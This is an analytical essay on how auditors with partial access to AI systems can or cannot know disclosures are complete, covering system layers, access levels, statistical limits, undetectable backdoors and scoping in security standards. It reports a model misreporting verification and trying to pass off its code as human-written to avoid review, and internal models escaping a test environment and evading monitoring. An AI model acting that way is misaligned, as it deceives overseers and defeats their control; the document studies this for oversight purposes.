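# Partial access to an AI system and whether overseers can know they have seen what matters

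## The layers of an AI system and the kinds of access to them

Outsiders who examine an AI system rarely see all of it. The company or public body that runs the system, its *operator*, usually decides which parts they may look at, with what tools and for how long. *Overseers*, such as regulators, boards of directors and the public, rely on the results. Most never examine the system themselves and depend on an *assessor*, a person or organisation that examines it on their behalf. Even if the assessor reports accurately on everything the operator showed, the overseer may still be wrong about the system, because what the assessor saw did not include the part that mattered.

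An AI system includes more than its model, the large neural network that turns input text into output text. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, describes the products as two configurations of the same network. In tests of cyberattack skills, Mythos 5 scored higher than any model Anthropic had evaluated before. Fable 5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because a filter passed such requests to Opus 4.8. An assessor who studied only the network would have found no difference between the two products.

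### Nine layers

Dividing an AI system into nine layers is useful for questions of access. Engineers also use the word "layers" for the successive stages of calculation inside a neural network. Those are *network layers*, and they all belong to one of the nine, the weights and activations.

*Weights* are the numbers fixed during training, and *activations* are the values the network computes from them while processing a particular input. Information that the model represents but does not put into words can stay hidden in this layer. Anthropic's researchers analysed the internals of Mythos 5 while it took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and found signs that it represented those actions as transgressions. It also often represented that it was being tested, but did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Weights can also hold dormant abilities. Casper,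 Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that fine-tuning (some further training) can reveal harmful ones.

The *training data and rewards* are the material the network learned from and the scores that steered it towards some answers and away from others. Without access to them, overseers may be unable to tell where a behaviour came from or why a test result looks so good. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect little more than memory. If a coding model was rewarded whenever the tests passed, even when it gave a false account of how it got them to pass, the finished product might also give false accounts, with nothing in it to show why.

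During training, the operator saves copies of the weights, called *intermediate checkpoints*. Without access to them, an overseer may be unable to tell how a trait developed or which version a published result describes. Anthropic tracked "grader awareness" in Mythos 5, roughly the model's attention to how its work would be scored, and found that it increased during training. An overseer with only the final copy could not have seen that increase. Much of the testing of whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons used an earlier copy without the safeguards against harmful answers. Anthropic did not directly compare that copy with the final one. It expects the two to have had broadly similar capabilities, which is plausible, but an outsider could not check this without both copies.

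*System prompts* are standing instructions that the operator writes and the model reads before the user's first message. They can contain rules that users never see, including fixes for the model's flaws. One new Anthropic model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had, and Anthropic addressed most of the problem by updating the system prompt of its own chat application while it worked on a remedy in training. Someone who tests the chat application sees the effect of that fix, which a developer who builds on the bare model may not get.

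The *tools and the program around the model* let a text generator take actions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and sorted each program into the same seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between the model's output and real actions, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the means of adding extensions. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code offers the model 43 tools. Overseers who can't see this layer may not know what the model is able to do or which actions it can take without approval. Tests of coding skill reveal little about the layer, since the developers of Mini-SWE-Agent report scores in the same range as programs a thousand times its size, though with different models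 and at different dates. The program can also change without notice. Fortune (2026) described a wave of complaints earlier that year from developers who said that changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code had made it worse.

*Filters and routing* control whether a request reaches the model and which model answers it. They can also hide which model replied. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and in Anthropic's own applications a flagged request went to Opus 4.8. At launch Anthropic put the share of affected sessions at under 5%, but that average doesn't show how often requests on a particular subject were affected. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside testers' experience, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.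 On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded.

One of these safeguards was originally invisible. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the first version of the system card stated that Fable 5 would silently give worse help to anyone using it to develop frontier language models, through altered prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the activations while the model runs) or light fine-tuning. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". When another model answers in the company's applications, the response now carries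 that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Forethought worries that an operator could in future apply a similar change to a handful of users and withdraw it quickly, while leaving its published training goals unchanged.

The remaining three layers lie inside the operator's organisation. *Monitors and logs* are the programs and people that watch what the system does, together with the records it leaves. Someone who sees only these can miss the gaps in them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, found while working with Anthropic's internal systems. A change to one setting caused the software to misclassify traffic from the company's own agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored.

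*Internal deployments* are an operator's uses of its own models, including unreleased ones. The riskiest system a company runs may be deployed only internally. Charnock and colleagues report that in July 2026, internal OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, evaded monitoring and compromised the production infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Someone assessing OpenAI's public products could not have seen that environment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of finding the flagship product in good order while missing a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company.

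*Staff and procedures* include who approves a release and who reads the monitors' alerts. Without access to this layer, an assessor may be unable to tell whether the documented safeguards work in practice. Access also affects the value of evidence from the other layers, because an assessor who knows how a document was produced and what incentives its writers had can better judge how far to trust it.

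A good result on one layer does not carry over to the whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or company by one of its parts, which can lead overseers to underestimate or overestimate risk. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside a program that chains many tool calls, while a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

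### Four kinds of access

Assessors and operators usually describe access by its depth, in terms that come from security and software testing. *Black-box access* lets an assessor only send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave each possible next word, or the raw text of its reasoning. *White-box access* lets an assessor inspect, run and modify the model's internals, including its weights. Casper and colleagues also introduced the term *outside-the-box access* for information around the model, such as documentation, source code, training data, internal test results and help from staff.

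Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, so an assessor with the weights can do anything that queries alone would allow. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. An assessor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, or retrain it to look for dormant abilities, but may still be unable to check the training data for bias. Having every document but no model would let the assessor check the data, but not send queries. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which the assessor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

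Papers define these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues class raw reasoning text as grey-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. The latter paper also treats information and time as separate dimensions, and builds numbered access levels from the combination. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, the system prompt and the record of tool calls, but not the weights or the training data. So an overseer who reads that an assessor had "grey-box access" cannot tell whether the assessor had word probabilities but no logs, or the reverse. A list of the layers the assessor could access would be more informative.

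The depth of access also doesn't determine which version of the system an assessor tests. An assessor with black-box access to Fable 5 tests the model and its filters together and can't study the filters separately. An assessor with black-box access to a copy that doesn't refuse requests learns more about what the model could do, but less about what a customer gets.

In practice, an examiner's depth of access tends to depend on who employs them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts internal teams, which may have full white-box access, with external researchers, who often have only black-box access. *AI Forensics* gives the external regulator as its typical black-box investigator, which places one of the main overseers among those with the least access. Internal teams do not see everything either, since users and outside researchers often find behaviour that did not appear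 in controlled tests.

### Correspondence, completeness and needed scope

At any depth of access, an overseer has to ask separately whether the evidence is genuine, whether any of it is missing, and whether it is enough to support the claim.

*Correspondence* means that the item shown is the same as the item in use. Testers who sent questions to Fable 5 and received answers from Opus 4.8 had a correspondence problem, because the answers were real but came from a different model than the one under test. Correspondence can also lapse. If the operator relaxes a filter or enables a new tool, an accurate finding from last month no longer describes the system in use, even though the weights are the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

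*Completeness* means that nothing relevant to the claim is missing from what the operator disclosed or showed to the assessor. Even if every item is genuine, the set may lack a log or model that would have changed the verdict. Brundage and colleagues see completeness as the core verification challenge for the most demanding audits.

The *needed scope* is the access required to confirm or refute the claim under assessment. The *granted scope* is the layers, time periods, tools and staff that the operator makes available. The *access gap* is the part of the needed scope that falls outside the granted scope. Its size depends on the claim, and for some claims it is zero. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) discusses the claim that an image classifier keeps a required accuracy when the pictures contain a specified kind of noise. An auditor can test this claim with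 only black-box access, by adding the noise, running the classifier and counting the errors.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Once the parties agree on what to presume and what rate of error to tolerate, they can calculate how much evidence they need. For example, an assessor might test the claim that an agent misleads its user in fewer than one session in a thousand. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, an assessor who drew *n* sessions at random would find no misleading session with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 sessions. So 3,000 clean sessions would be decent support for the claim, provided that they were drawn at random and the assessor can recognise a misleading answer. No number of sessions would show what the developers intended or whether they followed good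 practice, and Cen and Alur list both among the blind spots of black-box audits. However, they also think that access to the entire training process is often unnecessary.

### A coding agent under partial access

In an invented case, an operator sells a coding agent, a model inside a program that reads a customer's files, edits them, runs tests and reports on what it did. The operator's engineers also use it. The operator claims that the agent does not deceive its users or the company's staff, and a regulator wants an assessor to check this. The operator lets the assessor query the released model and read its system prompts and a selection of logs. This is black-box access plus a little outside-the-box access, although *AI Forensics* would class much of it as grey-box.

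| Layer | What the assessor gets | What could bear on the claim and stay unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Outputs only | Signs that the model represents a statement as false while producing it |
| Training data and rewards | Nothing | Rewards for reports that merely look successful |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Nothing | When misleading reports first appeared, and whether later training removed them |
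| System prompts | The prompts that the operator hands over | Any other prompts, such as those for internal use |
| Tools and program | Traces in the logs | What the program drops from the model's memory or from the report to the user |
| Filters and routing | Answers that have already passed through them | Which model answered, and which requests never reached it |
| Monitors and logs | The selected logs | All other logs, the alerts, and whatever nobody monitored |
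| Internal deployments | Nothing, unless the selection happens to include internal sessions | Work with the company's engineers, perhaps with wider permissions or unreleased models |
| Staff and procedures | Nothing | Engineers' complaints about the agent, and what became of them |

The system prompts are the only layer that the operator says it has shared in full, and the assessor cannot confirm that the set is complete. The assessor has partial access to the logs. It cannot see the other seven layers directly, but it can see some of their effects through queries and logs.

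The claim is weakest where it concerns the company's own staff. The shortcomings that Anthropic recorded in Mythos 5 include reporting a production release as healthy without sufficient verification, saying it had tested work end to end when it had not, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The assessor of the invented agent could send the released model a great many queries without ever reproducing the attempt to avoid review, because that requires a workplace where code from an AI gets a second review and code from a person does not.

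## Why the visible layers cannot show that nothing is missing

The assessor of the hypothetical coding agent could read every log that the operator selected, however carefully, and still not know whether the other logs record an attempt to avoid review. The same problem arises with any system that outsiders see only in part. Statisticians treat it as a question of *identifiability*, which is whether a given kind of data could answer a question, even in unlimited amounts.

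### What the visible part can settle

The argument has five steps.

1. The whole system consists of a visible part, *v*, and a hidden part, *h*. The visible part is everything in the granted scope, including every output that the assessor obtains there. The hidden part is all the rest.
2. The assessor sees only *v*, so two systems with the same *v* must get the same verdict.
3. Therefore *v* settles a question about the system only if the answer is the same for every *h* that is compatible with *v*.
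4. Whether the operator left out anything relevant is a question about *h*.
5. If *v* is compatible both with an *h* that contains something relevant and with an *h* that does not, then *v* cannot settle that question.

An overseer therefore needs an independent constraint to know that a disclosure is complete. Such a constraint is a fact from outside *v* that ties *h* to *v* and rules out cases where something relevant is missing.

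The condition in step 3 is standard in research on missing data. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) treats a property as identified only if any two full distributions that produce the same observed data either both have it or both lack it. A full distribution covers the complete data and the way parts of them go missing. If the condition fails, more data of the same kind cannot fix this. According to *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019), even unlimited sampling would recover only the distribution of the observed data.

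In practice, most disputes will be about step 5, whether both kinds of *h* are compatible with *v*. Sometimes they are not. In the earlier example of 3,000 clean sessions, the sessions that the assessor read were evidence about the unread ones because they were drawn at random. If the operator had picked the 3,000, the same clean record would be compatible with any number of bad sessions among the rest.

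Partial answers are possible too. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions, and the operator hands over 60,000 of its own choosing, none of which misleads the user. The share of misleading sessions is then between 0 and 40%. This range is wide, but it rules out any higher share, provided that the total of 100,000 is correct.

Database researchers have a formal definition of completeness that fits the problem well. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) defines an incomplete database as a pair of databases, an ideal one that holds every true record and an available one that holds some of them. A query is complete if it returns the same answer from both. For example, a query about primary-school pupils in the Italian district of Merano is complete if the available database contains all the primary schools there and all their pupils, even if it lacks records on other subjects. So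 an operator can withhold a lot of information and still answer a particular question completely. But the available database alone cannot show that an answer is complete. Someone has to state that certain parts of the database are complete, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that statement.

### Error rates when two systems look alike

Certainty is a high standard, and an overseer might be content with an assessor who is usually right. There is a limit on that as well. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of what the assessor sees when nothing relevant is missing, and P₁ the distribution when something is. The assessor follows some rule for raising an alarm. Its false-alarm probability, α, is the chance of an alarm under P₀, and its miss probability, β, is the chance of no alarm under P₁. The *total variation distance* between P₀ and P₁, written TV, is the largest difference between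 the probabilities that they give to the same set of views. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every possible rule,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove the bound, let *R* be the set of views that trigger an alarm. Then α is P₀(*R*) and β is 1 − P₁(*R*), so their sum is 1 minus the difference P₁(*R*) − P₀(*R*). By definition that difference is at most TV, so the sum is at least 1 − TV. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) also shows that an overseer reaches this bound exactly by raising the alarm whenever the view is at least as likely under P₁ as under P₀. The proof is an example of Le Cam's two-point method, which needs only two cases that are hard to tell apart.

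If the hidden part does not affect the view, TV is 0 and the two error probabilities add up to at least 1. An assessor who wrongly suspects only 5% of complete disclosures will then miss at least 95% of the incomplete ones, and no analysis of the view can do better than random guessing. Cen and Alur liken the starting hypothesis of an audit to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. When the views are identical, no evidence from the granted scope can meet that burden, so the presumption decides the outcome.

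Usually the views differ a little. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the two-point method to models that behave safely except on certain trigger inputs, which are rare in tests but may be common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold in a snowy region. If triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and the assessor draws *m* inputs at random, then α + β is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. With one trigger in 10,000 inputs, the sum is still at least 0.74 after 3,000 tests, and the assessor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger. Adapting each query to the previous answers does not solve the problem in the worst case. If the triggers are scattered at random, the assessor's chance of ever hitting one is still at most *m*ε, which is 30% for 3,000 queries.

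The same bound limits estimates of how much harm a model will do. Suppose half of all real inputs are triggers, triggers always cause harm, and other inputs never do. Any estimate of the harm rate based on those 3,000 tests then has an expected error of at least 9 percentage points in the worse of the two cases.

### What a clean audit is worth

Overseers often have to act on an audit that found nothing, so they need to know how much that result should reassure them. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the system has a serious fault. Let *c* be the share of such faults visible within the granted scope, and *d* the probability that the assessor detects a visible one. Assume that the assessor never reports a fault that isn't there.

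If there is a fault, the audit finds it with probability *cd* and comes out clean with probability 1 − *cd*. If there is none, the audit is always clean. The overall probability of a clean audit is therefore *p*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 − *pcd*. By Bayes' theorem,

P(fault | clean audit) = *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

With a prior probability of 10%, the results are as follows.

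| Share of faults visible (*c*) | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If an assessor catches nine in ten visible faults, the same clean report can mean that the risk has fallen about ninefold or not at all, depending on *c*. Repeated independent audits of the same layers would push *d* towards 1, but at *c* = 0.5 the probability of a fault would never drop below 5.3%. Because only the product *cd* enters the formula, a perfect search of half the places where faults might be lowers that probability exactly as much as a search of all of them that catches half the faults.

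Veterinary scientists use the same reasoning to decide whether a country is free of an animal disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the standard method. The analyst first estimates the probability that surveillance would detect the infection if it were present above a chosen level. This probability corresponds to *cd*. The analyst then calculates the probability that the population is free of infection. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a parasitic tapeworm in the Nordic countries, states the method's two assumptions, that every result was negative and that follow-up tests rule out false positives. An AI assessor can meet the second assumption by investigating each alarm until its cause is clear.

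AI overseers lack the veterinarians' knowledge of coverage. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* describes a study of a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, for which both countries supplied census data on the animals by area. The researchers knew which areas nobody had sampled, left them out of the calculation and stated that the results held only for the rest. An overseer of an AI company usually has no such census of models, logs and internal uses. It may know *d* fairly well, because an assessor can plant known faults and count how many its methods catch, but without a census it doesn't know its coverage, *c*.

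Counting layers is a poor substitute, since *c* measures where faults would be if there were any. An operator could open eight of the nine layers and still leave *c* close to zero, if the faults that matter tend to sit in the ninth. If an overseer is merely unsure about *c*, it can use an average. With even odds on 1 and 0.2, the probability of a fault after a clean audit comes to 4.9%. But that average has to be taken over the cases in which a fault exists, and an operator that knows of a fault has a reason to draw the scope around it. Suppose that operators with nothing to hide show everything, while those with a fault always withhold the layer that contains it. Most audits would then have a very wide scope, and a clean one would still leave the probability at 10%. (Whether a refusal of access should itself raise *p* is a separate matter.)

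### Full access to the weights

Complete access to a layer does not always settle the questions about that layer. The best evidence comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could plant a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by altering the application very slightly. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

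"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, and the one about black-box access is very general. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, then for every procedure that trains a classifier, there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by queries, because it cannot find even one input on which the original model and the backdoored one differ.

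The white-box result covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, where the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and learns only the output weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network of this kind from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. For a related type of one-hidden-layer network, the proof instead assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random graph.

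Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Developers normally adjust random starting weights over many rounds of further training, and the paper leaves open whether these backdoors could survive that. The theorem therefore does not prove that nobody can audit the weights of a large language model. But it does matter for audits of training, because the trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers. A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model if the client did not also check how those numbers were generated.

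*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for some deep networks. It assumes that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences too much, and that inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Under these assumptions, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are close in total variation, even with every weight included. The two-point bound therefore applies to all assessors, however much computing power they have. If the distance is 0.05, the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.95.

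Anyone with the key to this backdoor can take any input and find a second one that the network maps to almost the same output, which could produce a false match in a screening system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but their trainers don't know how to find them. The weights do not record whether the trainer has this knowledge, so it belongs to *h* even when *v* includes the entire network.

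The theorem guarantees a small distance only if the first network layer strongly compresses its input. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small working example on pictures of clothing, but did not calculate the distance for a network of that size. They also report that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, though well hidden, gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. They describe a 2024 extension that covers some language models, but it is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

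Other replies narrow the threat without letting an assessor conclude from the weights that a model is clean. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, then a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as attack and reconstruction either both succeeded or both failed. But the defender needs labelled trigger inputs as well as the weights, and Kaneko notes that white-box access alone does not yield representative ones. An assessor who has never seen the backdoor fire therefore has no trigger examples to train on.

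In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. This is feasible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, as long as the attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is not feasible for polynomial-size circuits, which cover practically any efficient computation.

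It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this works for some tasks with only black-box access. Their proofs assume that the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function of the input. That is a strong assumption for a coding agent's work, but where it holds, the overseer no longer needs the assessor to find the backdoor.

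### When hidden layers leave traces

One objection to this argument is that the layers of a real system affect one another. Rewards during training shape the answers users get, and a tool the operator never mentioned may appear in a log. If hidden parts always left such traces, the visible part would be enough to show whether anything was missing.

What is hidden often does leave traces in the visible layers. The testers who sent questions to Fable 5 learned from Claude Code's logs that Opus 4.8 had answered some of them. Such a trace makes P₀ and P₁ differ, and the two-point bound then allows low error rates. The missing-data literature has a precise counterpart. If a survey has two yes-or-no questions and people may leave either or both blank, each person has nine possible results, so describing an arbitrary distribution of results takes eight numbers. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit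 Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) examines assumptions about the full data, including the blanks, that leave only seven numbers free. A model with seven free numbers cannot fit every possible distribution of results, so the visible answers can refute an assumption about the invisible ones.

The visible answers can refute an account of the blanks, but they cannot confirm it in the same way, because a different account may fit them equally well. Similarly, in an audit, one log entry that mentions a model missing from the operator's list proves that the list is incomplete, but even a thousand logs without such an entry support the list only to the extent that a hidden model would have appeared in them.

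The objection therefore holds only under three fairly demanding conditions. First, the hidden part must have affected a visible layer during the period the assessor can examine, which a dormant backdoor or an internal model kept separate from the public product has not done. Second, the assessor must know what that layer would look like if nothing were missing. Third, the operator must not have been able to remove the trace. The testers of Fable 5 were well placed on the third condition because they were reading logs of their own sessions, but an assessor who receives logs selected by the operator is not. Even direct testing can fail to meet it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests in advance can change how a model behaves on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

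Deeper access can make faint traces easier to detect. Srivastava also considers an assessor with a probe, a tool that reads from the model's internals whether a trigger condition is active. He rates the probe's quality, γ, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are almost useless. With γ = 0.8, about 62,000 samples from real use are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. With γ = 0.2, it takes about a million. The assessor also has to know how good the probe is and needs samples that represent real use. If the operator supplies both, the assessor again has to ask whether anything is missing from what the operator provided.

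The most useful constraint for showing that nothing is missing is an independent upper limit on what could exist. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) describes a database result by Fan and Geerts that uses such a limit. They assume a master database that is known to be complete and that limits what other databases can contain. If a query on one of those databases returns every record the limit allows, its answer must be complete. For the coding agent, a reliable outside count of 100,000 sessions would serve as the master database, and an assessor who held 100,000 distinct, genuine session logs would know that the operator had withheld none.

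## How software and security reviews set the scope of access

Reviewers in other fields also rarely have a complete, independent count of what they are supposed to examine. Most established reviews set a written scope and limit the final statement to it. They differ mainly in who sets the scope and in what the reviewer must do when something important falls outside it.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find ways around its security. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set out the procedure in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which is still the latest edition from NIST, the US standards agency. They recommend that the testers and the organisation's security staff write a plan together. The plan lists the systems the testers may touch, usually by network address, and those they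 must leave alone. For example, an organisation might exclude its payroll database because it cannot risk an interruption. If some of the systems run on another company's network, that company usually has to agree in writing as well.

For tests that involve real attacks, the two sides often sign *rules of engagement*. These contain the same information as the plan and authorise actions that the organisation's policies normally forbid. NIST's template includes an "exclude list" and a signature page where the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management confirm that they understand the limits.

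The organisation being tested makes the final decision on what testers may access. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to check that every public address on the list of targets belongs to the organisation, so that they do not attack someone else's systems by mistake. That check does not reveal addresses that the organisation left off the list. A scan may find unlisted machines, but only in the parts of the network that testers are allowed to scan.

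The access and information that testers receive depend on the attacker they imitate. Testers imitating an outsider get little more than the target addresses and collect the rest from public sources. Testers imitating an insider get some access to the network and the information that an ordinary employee, or sometimes an administrator, would have. If the plan includes both tests, the outside test usually comes first so that the testers do not bring inside knowledge to it. Giving testers little information can therefore be deliberate. They do not need internal documents to test the claim that an outsider without inside knowledge could not break in.

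Many testers call these arrangements black-box, grey-box and white-box tests, according to how much they know beforehand. The NIST guide applies the terms to examining software, where white-box techniques analyse the source code, black-box techniques test the finished program without it, and grey-box testing combines the two. Scarfone and colleagues consider white-box techniques more efficient for finding flaws in custom-built software. But reading the source code does not reveal faults in the interfaces between components, or faults that arise when someone compiles, installs or configures the program. The code may also differ from the product in use. An assessor who had read every line of the program around a coding agent would still have to run it with the actual model and settings.

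The testers' report describes the weaknesses they found, rates the risks and recommends fixes. If they found nothing, the report shows only that these testers, using the permitted methods in the time they had, found no way into the listed systems. Real attackers can take as long as they need and use any technique. Scarfone and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests with reviews of documents, settings and logs. They also describe covert tests, which senior managers approve but the IT staff do not know about. These tests cover fewer systems and weaknesses, but they give a better picture of everyday security because the staff are not on alert.

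### Common Criteria

Penetration tests have no standard depth, so buyers who want to compare products can instead look for a certificate under the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT security. The developer normally writes a *security target*, which defines the *target of evaluation* and lists the security requirements it should meet. The target of evaluation may be a whole product or only part of one, in a particular version and configuration. A laboratory evaluates it, and a national certification body issues the certificate. User groups and governments can limit the developer's choices by publishing *protection profiles*, which set common requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls.

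The Common Criteria standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and each requires more evidence than the one before. "Semi-formal" descriptions use a restricted notation with defined meanings, and "formal" ones use mathematics.

| Level | Design evidence | Source code | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of functions and interfaces | Not required | Independent tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses |
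| EAL2 | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | Not required | Adds the developer's own tests, some of which the evaluator confirms |
| EAL3 | Architectural design | Not required | Fuller coverage of the security functions |
| EAL4 | Modular design and complete description of interfaces | Available for all security functions, with a subset used in the analysis | Resistance to somewhat stronger attackers |
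| EAL5 | Semi-formal modular design | The implementation of the security functions | Resistance to moderately strong attackers |
| EAL6 | Complete semi-formal design and a formal model of selected security policies | Adds a complete mapping between code and design | Resistance to strong attackers |
| EAL7 | Adds a formal high-level design | As for EAL6 | Evaluator confirms all the developer's tests |

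An evaluator can complete EAL1 without the developer's help, using the product as customers receive it. From EAL2, the developer has to supply design information and test results. From EAL4, the evaluator also needs source code. EAL4 is the highest level developers are likely to find affordable for an existing product. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits mathematical analysis.

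These details come from the 2022 edition, which users must apply together with the latest corrections. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long. In April 2026, the international standards organisation ISO published a new edition of the part that defines the levels (ISO, 2026).

Higher levels require deeper evidence but do not change which parts of the product are evaluated. A developer could obtain a high level for a small component, and the certificate would provide little evidence about the rest of the product. Anything outside the target of evaluation is treated as part of its environment, and the buyer has to satisfy the assumptions about that environment listed in the security target. The certificate supports the claim that this version, in this configuration and environment, met the listed requirements at the stated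 level.

Under Common Criteria, a developer may add requirements to an evaluation assurance level (EAL), which the standard calls augmentation, but may not remove any. A developer who withholds the source code therefore cannot claim "EAL4 without the source code" and must seek a lower level.

### Payment cards and government cloud services

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to merchants and service providers that handle payment card data, gives the organisation less freedom to choose a small target. The organisation documents its own scope, but the standard determines what must be in it. Under version 4.0.1, the scope includes the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data. It also includes systems with unrestricted connections to those systems, and anything else that could affect the security of the data. A server that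 never handles a card number may therefore be in scope because an intruder could use it to reach one that does.

An organisation can shrink the scope through *segmentation*, isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network. Without segmentation, the whole network is in scope. The organisation must have penetration testers try to cross the barriers at least once a year, or every six months for service providers, and after any change to the barriers. It must also confirm the scope on the same schedule and after any significant change, which includes tracing where card data flows and looking for card data in places where it should not be.

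An assessor then checks the scope and examines documents, settings, staff practices and samples of systems. The final attestation lists the services the assessment covered and those it did not. If the assessor left any requirement untested, the attestation must describe the assessment as partial. The attestation supports a claim that the systems in the stated scope complied with the standard on the date of the assessment, but it does not guarantee that nobody can steal card data.

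FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets the scope of a review with an *authorisation boundary*. The cloud provider draws the boundary and describes it in a security plan, with diagrams of the components and the flow of data. An independent assessor tests the controls inside it, and a federal official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the agency. The official can ask for changes to the boundary before accepting it. FedRAMP's newer rule on minimum assessment scope, introduced in 2025, requires the provider to include whatever is likely to handle the government's data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

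The provider has to identify the outside services it depends on and account for their risks. If a service already has a FedRAMP authorisation, the provider can rely on that. The final decision covers only the cloud service described in the plan, so an agency cannot assume that it extends to the provider's other products.

### SOC 2 and subcontractors

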